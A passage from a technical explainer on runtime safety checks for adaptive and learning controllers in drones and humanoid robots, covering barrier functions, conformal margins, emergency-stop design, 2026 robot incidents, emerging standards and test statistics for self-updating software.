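D_RF is the set of conditions in which a given recovery function works, and D_M is the set in which a given monitor can detect trouble. The aircraft is protected only where at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work, and the designer must keep it within those conditions. If a machine's brakes work on any floor but its distance sensor works only in clean air, the machine is protected from hitting the wall only in clean air.

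ASTM revised the standard partly to let designers upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. The 2021 edition includes an appendix on a neural-network adaptive flight controller for a drone.

Following the standard does not amount to approval by an aviation authority. The standard leaves numerical requirements to the designer, including how reliable the verified components must be and how many false alarms are acceptable. It requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control switches, but only recommends that they prevent frequent switching. It also advises them not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

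### What a check costs

One drawback is that the check can intervene unnecessarily. If it makes 50 decisions a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million decisions, it interrupts the machine about every five and a half hours. Operators who get used to false alarms may start to ignore the check or switch it off. Air Combat Command therefore has a design rule that Auto GCAS should activate only when it has to. This rule conflicts with keeping a wide safety margin. On the VISTA, the check began to intervene well before the jet reached its altitude floor.

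The machine can also switch back and forth between controllers. Suppose the fallback brakes slightly harder than the monitor predicts. After one step the machine is back inside the safe set, so the monitor returns control. The controller speeds the machine up again, and the monitor takes control away. The machine stays safe but judders against the limit. A common remedy is to return control only at a wider margin, such as when the machine could stop with 30 cm to spare. Blending has a similar problem. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the VISTA bounced gently up and down as λ rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they chose to leave more with the pilot.

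Adaptation can make this worse. If the controller commands acceleration and the check applies the brakes, an adaptation law that doesn't account for the override may raise the gain to make up for the missing acceleration, as it would with a saturated motor. The higher gain makes the next override more likely. The machine never hits the wall, but it may never do any useful work. The remedies for saturation also work here. The designer can give the adaptation law the command that reached the actuators, or pause adaptation during an override. Neither remedy weakens the safety argument, because the proof by Wan and colleagues already allows the controller to have all the information the check has.

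The biggest drawback may be that the safe set is too small to work in. Suppose the designer allows for brakes of 3 m/s², a delay of 0.2 seconds and a distance sensor that could be wrong by 10 cm. The check then acts 1.17 m from the wall instead of 0.7 m. It also blocks all movement towards the wall once the sensor reads 10 cm or less, so a machine that has to place parts against the wall cannot do its job. Some machines have a more basic difficulty, because the fallback must also be safe. A cart can brake to a halt, but a jet has to keep flying, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

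A better sensor, a faster brake or a more accurate estimate of the braking would enlarge the safe set. The machine could measure its braking as it runs, but the check would then depend on something the software learns.

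## Checks that must learn a changing machine

A check that assumes a fixed braking figure stops protecting the machine once the brakes wear. A check that measures the braking can adjust for wear, but a wrong measurement then does as much harm as a worn brake pad. Measuring also puts an adaptive parameter back inside the component that engineers were supposed to verify.

The unverified controller also influences what the check learns. Suppose the check sets its safety margin from how well it predicted the last minute of motion, and the controller drove gently during that minute. The predictions were good, so the margin is small, and the machine starts its next hard manoeuvre with too little room. Wan and colleagues excluded such problems by requiring that no controller can weaken the check, but a check that learns from the machine's motion may not meet that requirement.

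### An estimate and a margin

Suppose a drone hovers at a distance x from a wall. It commands a speed u away from the wall, and the wind adds an unknown drift d:

$$\dot{x} = u + d$$

The check uses x as its barrier function and never lets the drone approach faster than 2x, so the permitted speed falls to zero at the wall. Since the check cannot observe d directly, it uses an estimate d̂ and a margin D for the error in that estimate:

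$$u \ge -2x - \hat{d} + D$$

If the controller keeps pushing towards the wall, the check holds the drone at this limit, and it settles at

$$x = \frac{D + d - \hat{d}}{2}$$

The drone stays on the correct side of the wall if the estimate is wrong by no more than D. With a margin of 1 m/s and a perfect estimate, it stops 50 cm short of the wall. With the same margin, if the wind pushes it towards the wall 1.4 m/s harder than estimated, it settles 20 cm past the wall.

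*Robust* methods fix both numbers in advance. If the drift could be up to 1 m/s in either direction, the designer sets d̂ to 0 and D to 1, and the check allows for every wind within that bound. The controller cannot weaken the check, because the check does not learn. However, the drone wastes 50 cm in still air, and the guarantee no longer holds when the wind exceeds the bound.

### Narrowing the range

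A check can also start with a wide range of possible values and remove those that its measurements rule out. Suppose the brakes on the machine approaching the wall could deliver anything from 2 to 6 m/s², and each measurement is accurate to within 0.5 m/s². At first the check must allow for the weakest braking, 2 m/s², so at a speed of 2 m/s it acts 1.2 m from the wall. A reading of 4.2 narrows the range to between 3.7 and 4.7, and a second reading of 3.9 narrows it to between 3.7 and 4.4. The weakest possible braking is now 3.7 m/s², so at the same speed the check can act 0.74 m from the wall.

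*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) combines this technique, called *set-membership identification*, with a barrier function. The range can only shrink, so the region open to the machine can only grow, and the paper proves that the machine stays safe while this happens. An earlier version, in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), did not let the machine approach the boundary, so in effect a machine 2 m from the wall could never have moved closer. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) also covers actuators of uncertain strength, such as brakes, but tests its method only on two numerical examples.

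A range that only shrinks works for a quantity that stays constant, but brakes wear. If the true braking falls to 3.5, a reading of 3.9 is still possible, and the check keeps a range that no longer contains the true value. Only a reading below 3.2 would contradict the whole range, and by then the machine may be too close to the wall to stop. The designer can let the range widen again between measurements, at the fastest rate the brakes could plausibly wear. This requires a second bound, on how fast the braking can change, and the machine can measure its braking only when it uses the brakes.

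Other adaptive barrier functions adjust a single best estimate and calculate a bound on its error. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022) does this for machines like drones, whose motors change their acceleration and so affect their position only indirectly. The method requires the unknown effect to reach the position no more directly than the motors do. An unknown force on the drone meets this requirement, but an unknown drift added directly to its velocity does not. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Barriers* that this family of methods also assumes the disturbance is a known pattern multiplied by unknown constants, so someone has to supply the pattern.

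### Margins from recent errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin without assuming that errors follow any particular pattern. In its basic form, the software sorts its last 99 prediction errors and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the margin. That assumption follows from what statisticians call *exchangeability*, and it fails when conditions change. If the wind rises, for example, the new errors will tend to be larger than the old ones.

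Pan and colleagues respond by giving recent errors more weight. That helps, but the margin can still cover fewer errors than intended. The size of the shortfall depends on how much conditions changed while the software was collecting the errors.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, adjust the margin after each result instead:

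$$q_{k+1} = q_k + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[S_k > q_k] - \alpha\big)$$

S is the latest error, q is the threshold it should stay below, α is the acceptable miss rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. The bracketed term is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, each miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and each success lowers it by 0.01. Nine successes cancel one miss, so over a long run the miss rate settles at 10% for any sequence of errors with an upper limit.

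The guarantee does not cover when the misses happen. If the threshold is 0.5 and a gust raises the error to 5 and keeps it there, the threshold takes 50 updates to catch up, or 2.5 seconds at 20 updates a second, and is too low throughout. Cherenson and Panagou's controller plans ten steps ahead and, to cover the whole plan, keeps ten thresholds and updates each one on every tenth step. With the same numbers, catching up would take 25 seconds.

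They also need an assumption about how fast the disturbance can change. The drone has no direct measurement of the disturbing force, so the software compares the drone's motion over the last half second with the model's prediction. A short, sharp gust may leave little trace in that comparison. If the disturbance can change at a rate of at most L, though, a peak of size D must add at least D²/2L to the error, provided the half-second window is long enough to contain it. The margin for the peak is then

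$$D = \sqrt{2Lq}$$

With q = 0.1 m/s and L = 2 m/s³, this is 0.63 m/s². If the wind can change four times as fast, the margin has to be twice as large.

Cherenson and Panagou tested the method by simulating a drone that had five seconds to fly 9 m past obstacles in a changing wind. The software adapted all roughly 5,600 weights in a network that predicted the wind's effect.

| Simulated flight | How often the margin covered the disturbance | Outcome |
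|---|---|---|
| Network adapts, conformal margin | 98.77% (target 90%) | Passed through a narrow gap |
| Network frozen, conformal margin | 94.0% | Margin too wide for the gap |
| Margin from a disturbance observer | 50% | Hit an obstacle |

The first two rows show the benefit of learning. The frozen network predicted the wind badly, so the margin grew until the drone could not pass. But the five-second flight has only 100 steps, in which each threshold can update at most ten times. A guarantee about the long-run average provides almost no assurance for so short a flight. The simulated force also included random noise that jumps from step to step, which breaks the assumption about how fast the force changes. The theorem assumes that the controller can always find a safe command, which gets harder as the margin widens.

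### Neural Barriers in simulation

Pan and colleagues used this kind of margin on a real drone. A small neural network learns the difference between the motion a simple model predicts and the drone's actual motion. The check corrects commands 100 times a second, while the software updates the margin 10 times a second and the network about twice a second. Training runs separately, without delaying the check. The previous network stays in use until the new one is ready, and the margin allows for the old network's growing errors.

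In the first simulation, a robot's assigned path was a circle entirely inside an obstacle, so the check had to keep the robot out the whole time. A force either pulled the robot steadily towards the centre or alternated between pulling and pushing. Each entry gives the robot's average distance from the obstacle and the share of time it spent past the boundary.

| Method | Steady pull | Alternating force |
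|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.61 m, 0% | 1.59 m, 0% |
| Adaptive, correct pattern supplied | 0.10 m, 0% | 0.28 m, 42.5% |
| Adaptive, constant force assumed | 0.04 m, 91.8% | 0.11 m, 46.7% |
| Neural network, approximate margin | 0.16 m, 0% | 0.36 m, 0% |
| Neural network, margin from the proof | 1.10 m, 0% | 2.62 m, 0% |

The adaptive barrier function worked very well when the force matched its assumptions but badly when the force varied. With several obstacles, its estimates sometimes diverged even with the correct pattern, and in one set of trials the robot's average distance was 4.9 billion metres.

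The last two rows use the same learning method with different margins. The software calculates the approximate margin by estimating the disturbance from changes in measured velocity. The proved margin comes from a theorem that assumes limits on how sharply the disturbance, the network's output and the motion can change. Under the alternating force, the proved margin kept the robot further away than the robust method did, so learning had no benefit in that case.

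### Neural Barriers in wind

For the real flights, Pan and colleagues used a 38-gram drone and three box fans that produced a 7.6 m/s wind. The drone followed a figure of eight for 150 seconds, about six laps, and had to stay at least 1 m horizontally from the centres of two obstacles. The planned path passed within about 0.8 m of each centre, so without the check the drone would have broken the limit on every lap.

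The results are averages over five flights. The depths are calculated on the assumption that the flights used the same barrier function as the simulation, the squared distance minus the squared limit. They are based on the average of each flight's worst moment, so the worst single flight may have gone deeper.

| Method | Time past the boundary | Greatest depth | Average distance from the obstacle |
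|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0% | None | 13 cm |
| Robust | 0.06% | None on average | 27 cm |
| Adaptive, pattern depends on position | 53.14% | 6 cm | 6 cm |
| Adaptive, constant force assumed | 53.01% | 7 cm | 6 cm |
| Neural network, starts after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| Neural network, starts after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.5 cm | 16 cm |
| Neural network, pre-trained | 0.41% | 1.5 cm | 14 cm |
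| Neural network, pre-trained further | 1.38% | 2.5 cm | 12 cm |

The drone collected data before its first training run, a wait called a *warm start*. Lengthening this wait from 4 seconds to 20 cut the time spent past the boundary from 2.1 seconds per flight to about 0.6, and the greatest depth past it from 12 cm to half a centimetre. Extra pre-training did not improve safety, because it let the drone fly closer to the obstacles, where it crossed the boundary more often.

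Pan and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees safety at all time" and that the pre-trained version preserved safety throughout. In their measurements, every version of the controller crossed the boundary, which contradicts both statements. The flights also used the approximate margin, which the theorem does not cover. The proved margin would probably have been useless in a room where the figure of eight is less than 5 m wide.

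Even a valid 90% guarantee would permit these crossings, because it applies to the margin at each moment rather than to the whole flight. The software updates the margin 1,500 times in a 150-second flight, so about 150 of those margins could be too small. Most would do no harm, because the drone is often far from an obstacle or the error pushes it away from one. Still, the 90% is not the chance of a safe flight. In simulation, with a target of 60%, coverage fell as low as 56.9%, and it was poor for roughly the first ten seconds, when the network had learned least.

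On safety alone, the robust method did best in the wind, with the drone past the boundary for about a tenth of a second per flight. Its bound also came from recent data, unlike the fixed bounds described earlier. The learning method's advantage was letting the drone fly 9 to 15 cm closer on average.

### A teacher and a student

In *Runtime Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a fallback controller that takes over in an emergency and also supplies training data for the controller it replaces. They call the learning controller the student and the fallback the teacher.

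1. The student drives the machine. Its command is the sum of a fixed part, based on a physics model, and a part from a neural network that keeps learning.
2. A coordinator calculates V = sᵀPs, where s lists the machine's deviations from its target and P weights them. The states with V at most 1 form a region inside the safety limits.
3. When V exceeds 1, the teacher takes over. It updates a simple physics model from the latest sensor data, then calculates a new feedback law that steers the machine to a point back inside the region. The calculation takes 10 to 40 milliseconds.
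4. The software replaces the student's unsafe action in the training data with a corrected one from the teacher.
5. After a set number of steps, the student takes over again.

*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) describes the same division of work for walking robots, whose response to a command depends on the ground. Cao and colleagues prove that under the teacher, a suitably weighted distance between the machine and its new target shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step. The proof assumes that the mismatch between the physics model and the real machine changes by only a limited amount across the region, and that the sensors and computers work. The teacher is therefore a robust controller whose model the software updates, and its guarantee still depends on a bound on how much that mismatch changes.

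They tested the design on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot. The student had learned in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s, keeping its speed within 0.3 m/s and its body height within 15 cm of their targets. The student could not keep the real robot safe without the teacher, even if it continued to learn. After learning with the teacher for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, it kept the robot safe with the teacher switched off. In other tests, the complete system coped with kicks, a side push, computing faults and loads of about 4 pounds dropped on the robot's back. These results show that the method can work, but they come mostly from videos and sample recordings, with no count of successes and failures.

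### When the teacher's model is wrong

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) revised the design. Their teacher takes over at an inner boundary, which leaves a buffer for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. The student stores the teacher's examples separately and draws more of them when the machine is near its limits. In a simulation of rough, icy ground, the teacher alone finished a course in 55.5 seconds. After 4,500 training episodes, the teacher and student together took 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy, also without a fall or collision.

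Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on model mismatch may not hold in conditions such as snow squalls. They therefore add software that estimates the mismatch and changes the teacher's commands to compensate. This may rescue the robot, but the safety component then depends on another estimate, which could be wrong or late.

A later comparison suggests that this concern is justified. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) introduced CogRun, which does all its sensing, learning and control on a 30-watt computer on the robot. The fallback calculates commands 200 times a second on the main processor, and the learner runs 20 times a second on the graphics processor, so a slow training step cannot delay the fallback. When choosing past experiences to learn from, CogRun favours those that are recent,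 frequent and similar to the present situation. As the robot nears its limits, CogRun mixes more of the fallback's past actions into the learner's command.

In one task, a four-legged robot learned to cross 30 m of forest with hidden holes under the leaves. In another, it learned to turn camera data directly into motion commands on a path of packed dirt and rounded stones. Cai and colleagues ran each of four systems on that path for 20 consecutive trips.

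| System | Falls | Collisions | Stuck on impassable ground | Completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The last completion figure is a correction, because the paper prints an impossible "118/20" and 11 is the number that fits the failures.

The two earlier systems were claimed to offer "assured safety" and "lifetime safety", yet each fell or hit something on 9 of its 20 trips in a comparison run by two of their own designers. This suggests that the real forest did not meet the theorems' assumptions, or that the added camera task exposed hazards the theorems do not cover, but it does not disprove the theorems.

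CogRun's better record is not evidence of a stronger guarantee either. Its fallback on this task includes the physics-based controller from Real-DRL, so much of the improvement probably comes from a learner that gets into dangerous situations less often. Twenty trips is also a small sample. If trips were independent, a system that fell or collided on 14% of them would still have a 5% chance of completing 20 without a fall or collision.

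### Caution, speed and guarantees

A stronger statistical guarantee needs more data, and the machine can change while the data is being collected. In the basic conformal method, a margin with 90% confidence needs at least 9 past errors, one with 99% needs 99, and one with 99.99% needs 9,999. At 100 errors a second, collecting 9,999 takes about 100 seconds, and the wind would have to stay much the same throughout. With fewer errors than the chosen confidence level requires, the method gives an infinite margin, which stops the machine. Pan and colleagues set their margin from about one second of data, or 120 errors, so it could adjust quickly to a gust but could not have supported much more than 99% confidence.

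A designer who wants fast learning and a small margin therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee. That can be reasonable if the limit is set some distance from the obstacle. Crossing the limit by 12 cm matters little when it is half a metre in front of the obstacle, but means a collision when it is the obstacle's surface. CogRun relies on this distance because its fallback takes over only after the robot has crossed the limit, which in the forest was 1.2 m from any obstacle.

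Where crossing the limit could injure someone, assuming a fixed worst case is safer, and the loss of performance may be small. A check that always assumes the weakest braking in the earlier range, 2 m/s², can still let the machine come within 0.7 m of the wall, but at 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

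## Stopping a machine that has gone wrong

Braking works as a fallback for the machine at the wall because it can stay where it stops. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can also brake, lock its joints and stay still without power. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A rocket cannot pause during ascent, so it must keep steering until it reaches orbit or its crew capsule has separated.

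A *safe state* is a condition that a machine can reach after a fault and stay in, without endangering anyone, until people have dealt with the fault. An aircraft's only safe state is on the ground, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying until a pilot or an automatic system can land it.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and control, summarises them.

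| Category | What the machine does | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once and comes to rest uncontrolled | An arm whose brakes clamp when the power fails |
| 1 | Slows under control, then loses power | A fast arm carrying a heavy part |
| 2 | Slows under control and stays powered | A robot that needs its motors to stand |

The standard's 2016 edition generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. It allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and something checks that the machine stays still. A humanoid robot that must remain standing after an emergency stop needs such an exception.

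A category 0 stop is attractive because it relies on few parts. A switch opens and the motors lose power, whatever the software is doing. A category 2 stop on a humanoid needs the battery, sensors, computer and leg motors to keep working. *Physical AI* therefore describes a *fallback ladder*, a ranked list of responses from which the robot takes one that does not rely on the failed part. It might correct the command, slow down under control, apply separate brakes or cut the power. Cutting the power needs checking even on a fixed arm, because an electromagnetic gripper will drop its load.

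### A safe state for each phase

The right response changes during a job, so the designer has to choose one for each phase. For a humanoid that carries boxes around a factory, the list of responses might begin like this.

| Phase | Safe state | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging from a hoist during tests | Hanging, unpowered | Cut the power |
| Standing with a box | Standing, still holding the box | Hold the arms still and keep balancing |
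| Walking | Standing on both feet | Take the steps needed to stop, then keep balancing |
| Already falling | Lying down, unpowered | Make the joints resist motion, then cut the power |

The software also needs to reliably detect which phase the robot is in. If it misidentifies walking as hanging from the hoist, it will cut the power and the robot will fall.

### How much time a balancing robot has

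Next, the designer calculates how long the stop can take. A simple model treats a walking robot as a single mass at a constant height h, balanced on one foot. If the mass is directly above that foot and moving at speed v, the robot can halt in one step only by putting its other foot down at a distance

$$s = \frac{v}{\omega}\,e^{\omega t}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/h}$$

ahead of the first, where t is the time until the other foot lands and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The distance grows exponentially because the robot is toppling forward the whole time.

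With the mass at 0.9 m, ω is about 3.3 per second. If the robot's longest step is 60 cm, the foot has to land within about 0.2 seconds at 1 m/s, or 0.4 seconds at 0.5 m/s. Suppose the monitor takes 0.05 seconds to detect a fault, the fallback controller needs another 0.05 to take over, and the leg takes 0.3 to swing. The total of 0.4 seconds is just quick enough at 0.5 m/s but much too slow at 1 m/s. At 1 m/s the robot needs several steps to stop, and the designer has to keep enough floor clear for them.

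Someone can press an emergency stop at any moment, including when the robot cannot stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a *safe-stoppable envelope*, the set of states from which a given fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable rest. The paper describes a neural network trained to recognise these states while the robot works, so that the robot can avoid leaving them. The envelope is specific to one fallback controller on one robot. If engineers change the fallback controller, or the robot picks up a heavy load that the training data did not include, the network's predictions may be wrong.

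*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) addresses stop commands that arrive when the robot may already be outside the envelope. Humanoids typically respond with the same fixed manoeuvre whether or not it can succeed. The paper's method estimates the chance that a learned stopping policy will work from the current state. If a safe stop looks infeasible, the robot switches to damping, in which the joints resist motion and the robot sinks instead of toppling freely. Because the estimate is learned, it is better suited to choosing between responses than to being the only proof that a stop will work.

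### Keeping the stop independent

The stop must work even when the adaptive software has failed. On a fixed arm, a relay can cut the motor power without involving the software. A balancing robot would fall without power, so it needs a second controller that can keep it upright, with its own fixed parameters and preferably its own processor. If the stop button only sends the main controller a command to stand still, the robot still depends on that controller's gains to balance, even if they have diverged.

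*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a way to stop a humanoid robot in a factory. An emergency-stop button triggers the stop, as does a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the work area, when a person or the robot breaks a beam. The robot must then reach a balanced standstill. It also stands still if a timer detects that the safety signal has stopped arriving. The design still depends on the robot's ability to balance, which the button and light curtain cannot provide.

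The robot also has its own laser-based obstacle stop, but the paper leaves this out of the safety case because nobody has established how reliable it is or whether it is independent of other parts. Designers could treat adaptive features the same way, using them where they help but not relying on them to make the stop safe.

### Restarting, and testing the stop

After any stop in that factory design, the safety logic stays locked until an operator clears the cause and acknowledges it, so the robot never restarts by itself. An adaptive machine needs another precaution because its parameters can keep changing while it is stopped.

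Suppose the carriage on its belt has no cap on its gain, and the gain has reached 10 when an operator brakes the carriage half a metre from its target. If the software keeps running, the adaptation law adds 0.25 to the gain every second. After 23 seconds the gain passes the stable limit of 15.7, and the loop will be unstable when the operator releases the brake. The software should therefore freeze the adaptive parameters when the stop begins.

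Before the restart, someone should save a copy of the frozen values for the investigation and then decide whether the machine should keep using them. If they may have contributed to the fault, the machine should return to values that engineers have verified. Those values may no longer suit a worn or damaged machine, so the first movements should be slow. Resetting a network with memory also means clearing the memory. The ankleless robot of Liu and colleagues would then lose the record of the fall that came before its stable walk.

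Engineers should test the stop with the heaviest load and at the highest speed. For example, cargo that increases the mass of the machine at the wall by half lengthens its stop from 0.7 m to 0.95 m. Tests of a humanoid should trigger the stop at many points in its stride, with its adaptive parameters at both ends of their permitted range. Engineers should also crash the adaptive software deliberately and check that the stop still works. It takes about 300 independent successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of stops fail in the conditions tested.

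### Two incidents in China in 2026

Around 20 August, videos spread of a humanoid robot that failed to stop during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Landymore (2026) reports in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* that the robot kept running at full speed well past the finish line, hit a padded wall, staggered backwards and fell, and that sparks burst from its hip. Futurism, the magazine that published the article, could not independently confirm the video, although several camera angles suggest that it is real.

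Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies the robot as an H1 made by the Chinese company Unitree. Mullick reports that it veered off course near the finish, hit equipment at the side of the track and buckled at the waist. Mullick and Landymore may be describing different views of one crash, or Mullick may have combined two crashes. Landymore mentions a second video, in which another Unitree robot could not slow down after a training run and hit an electrical box.

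Similar failures followed at the Games themselves. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that some robots could not brake after their races and hit the safety wall. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told Yicai that motion control becomes extremely hard at very high speeds and that poor control can throw a robot off balance on a bend. He was speaking about fast robots in general, not explaining the practice crash. Reuters photographs in Geo News' *Faster, stronger, (occasionally) upright* (2026) show staff and a firefighter putting out a robot that caught fire after a 100-metre heat on 22 August.

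Nobody has published evidence that adaptation caused any of these failures, and a fixed controller could fail in the same way. The winner of the 100-metre final finished in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 m/s. A running robot brakes by landing its feet ahead of its body. If the line from its feet to its centre of mass leans back by 15° on average, it slows at about 2.6 m/s² and needs about 25 metres to stop from that speed. A robot that works exactly as designed will hit the wall if the track has less room than that after the finish line.

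The second incident took place on 7 September in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), a humanoid robot suddenly kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand during a routine test. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. Ζώταλη's *Κίνα* (HuffPost Greece, 2026) adds that laboratory security cameras recorded the robot making spinning kicks just after a movement test began, some very close to the operator's face.

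The reports disagree on other basic facts. Ζώταλη calls it a Unitree robot and says that the kick hit a mobile phone. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Only RT en Español, a Russian state outlet, gives specific causes. It reports that the developers, whom it does not name, blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Neither explanation mentions software that changes its own parameters. Establishing the cause would require the robot's logs and a replay like the one described for the X-15.

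Whatever the cause, the operator was standing too close for a hand-held stop to protect him. A robot foot moving at 5 m/s covers a metre in 0.2 seconds, far less time than a person needs to press a button. If the remote also carried the stop button, he lost that with the first kick too. A test team can avoid both problems by keeping everyone outside the robot's reach and giving a second person a separate stop button.

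### Standards for robots that balance

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, reports that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stays stable without active control. It calls stability the critical bottleneck for humanoids, which weigh 66 kg on average and can fall on someone they were not touching.

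In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of the first part of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). This part covers the robot as an "incomplete machine", before anyone installs it for a particular job, and does not apply where the public has access. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around; ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing machines; and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. A humanoid walking around a factory therefore had no ISO safety standard of its own.

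The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or wheels. As of June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from a vendor in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records that a project to adopt the standard in Europe started in January 2026.

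The draft will not cover many humanoids, because it excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control and robots outside industrial workplaces, such as those in homes or at public races. A separate second part will cover installing robots for particular jobs.

China is moving faster on national standards. Its first six for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily (北京日报) interview with an engineer whose centre led the drafting of the motion-control part. The standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. They also require a robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, in which time a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1 cm. These limits make a prompt stop easier, but they do not define a safe state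 or prove that the robot can reach one. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with safety governance among the subjects.

An international test standard for legged robots also appeared in 2026. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes trials on stairs, slopes and obstacles, which measure how well a robot moves. A manufacturer has to show separately that the robot can stop. Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, a factory's strongest option is probably to keep people out of the robot's reach with fences and light curtains, although this gives up the shared workspace, one of the main reasons for buying a humanoid.

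## Approving changes that outlast a single run

A fence protects people from whatever a robot does, including anything it has newly learned to do. Without a fence, someone has to decide after each retained update whether the tests and proofs behind the earlier approval still cover the software.

### How many failure-free hours a version needs

Suppose a machine fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). Engineers who have seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

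$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

It takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or 125 days of continuous running, to show that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If it fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours. Designers of large civil aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any one cause. Testing a single aircraft for long enough to show this would take about 340,000 years, so they rely mostly on analysis.

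A robot that updates itself every night runs each version for only 24 hours. If a version runs that long without failing, engineers can rule out only failure rates higher than one every eight hours.

Failure-free days with different versions are evidence of the versions' average failure rate, but weaker evidence about any single version. After 100 days with 100 versions, the robot has run for 2,400 hours without a failure, which shows that the versions' average failure rate is below one per 800 hours. Today's version could still fail every eight hours if the other 99 were nearly perfect.

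The 100 days do provide some evidence about the process that produces the updates. If that process stays the same and each new version is like a random draw from it, the chance that tomorrow's version fails during its day is at most about 3%. This argument doesn't hold if the robot also changes how it learns.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant. The carriage on its belt, with no cap on its gain, ran well for 21.5 minutes and then became unstable. Running 18,000 separate ten-minute tests would produce 3,000 failure-free hours but miss this instability, because every test would end too early. For software whose parameters can drift, some test runs have to last as long as the machine will run in service.

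### Evidence from a check that stays the same

A fixed check on commands is the simplest way to carry evidence from one version of the controller to the next. Wan and colleagues proved a bound for such a check that does not depend on the controller, so a nightly update does not change the bound. Test hours for the check can also accumulate across versions.

But those hours are useful only if they tested the check. A cautious controller might run for 3,000 hours and come close to a wall only twice. If the next version often drives fast towards walls, the check has almost no record in that situation. It is better to count how often the check had to act, and to add artificial cases in testing.

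Frequent corrections by the check can also conceal an unsafe policy, so Zhou and colleagues recommend logging the commands that the software proposed separately from the ones the machine executed. If the check intervened ten times on Monday and 200 times on Tuesday, Tuesday's update deserves investigation even if the machine hit nothing.

### Changes that need no new proof

Some changes cannot break a property that engineers have already proved. Diana Gordon, then at the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked out which ones in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000).

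Her agents follow plans made of a limited number of states, with rules for moving between them. In her main example, one rover collects samples on another planet and hands them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. Engineers specify properties the plan must have, such as that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and that whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander eventually receives something. Before launch, a *model checker*, a program that searches every state the plan can reach, confirms that the properties hold. The agents then adapt their plans as they work.

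Gordon proved what each kind of change does to properties that held before it.

| Change to the plan | "This never happens" | "This eventually follows" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition between states, or narrow the condition for taking it | Still holds | Still holds |
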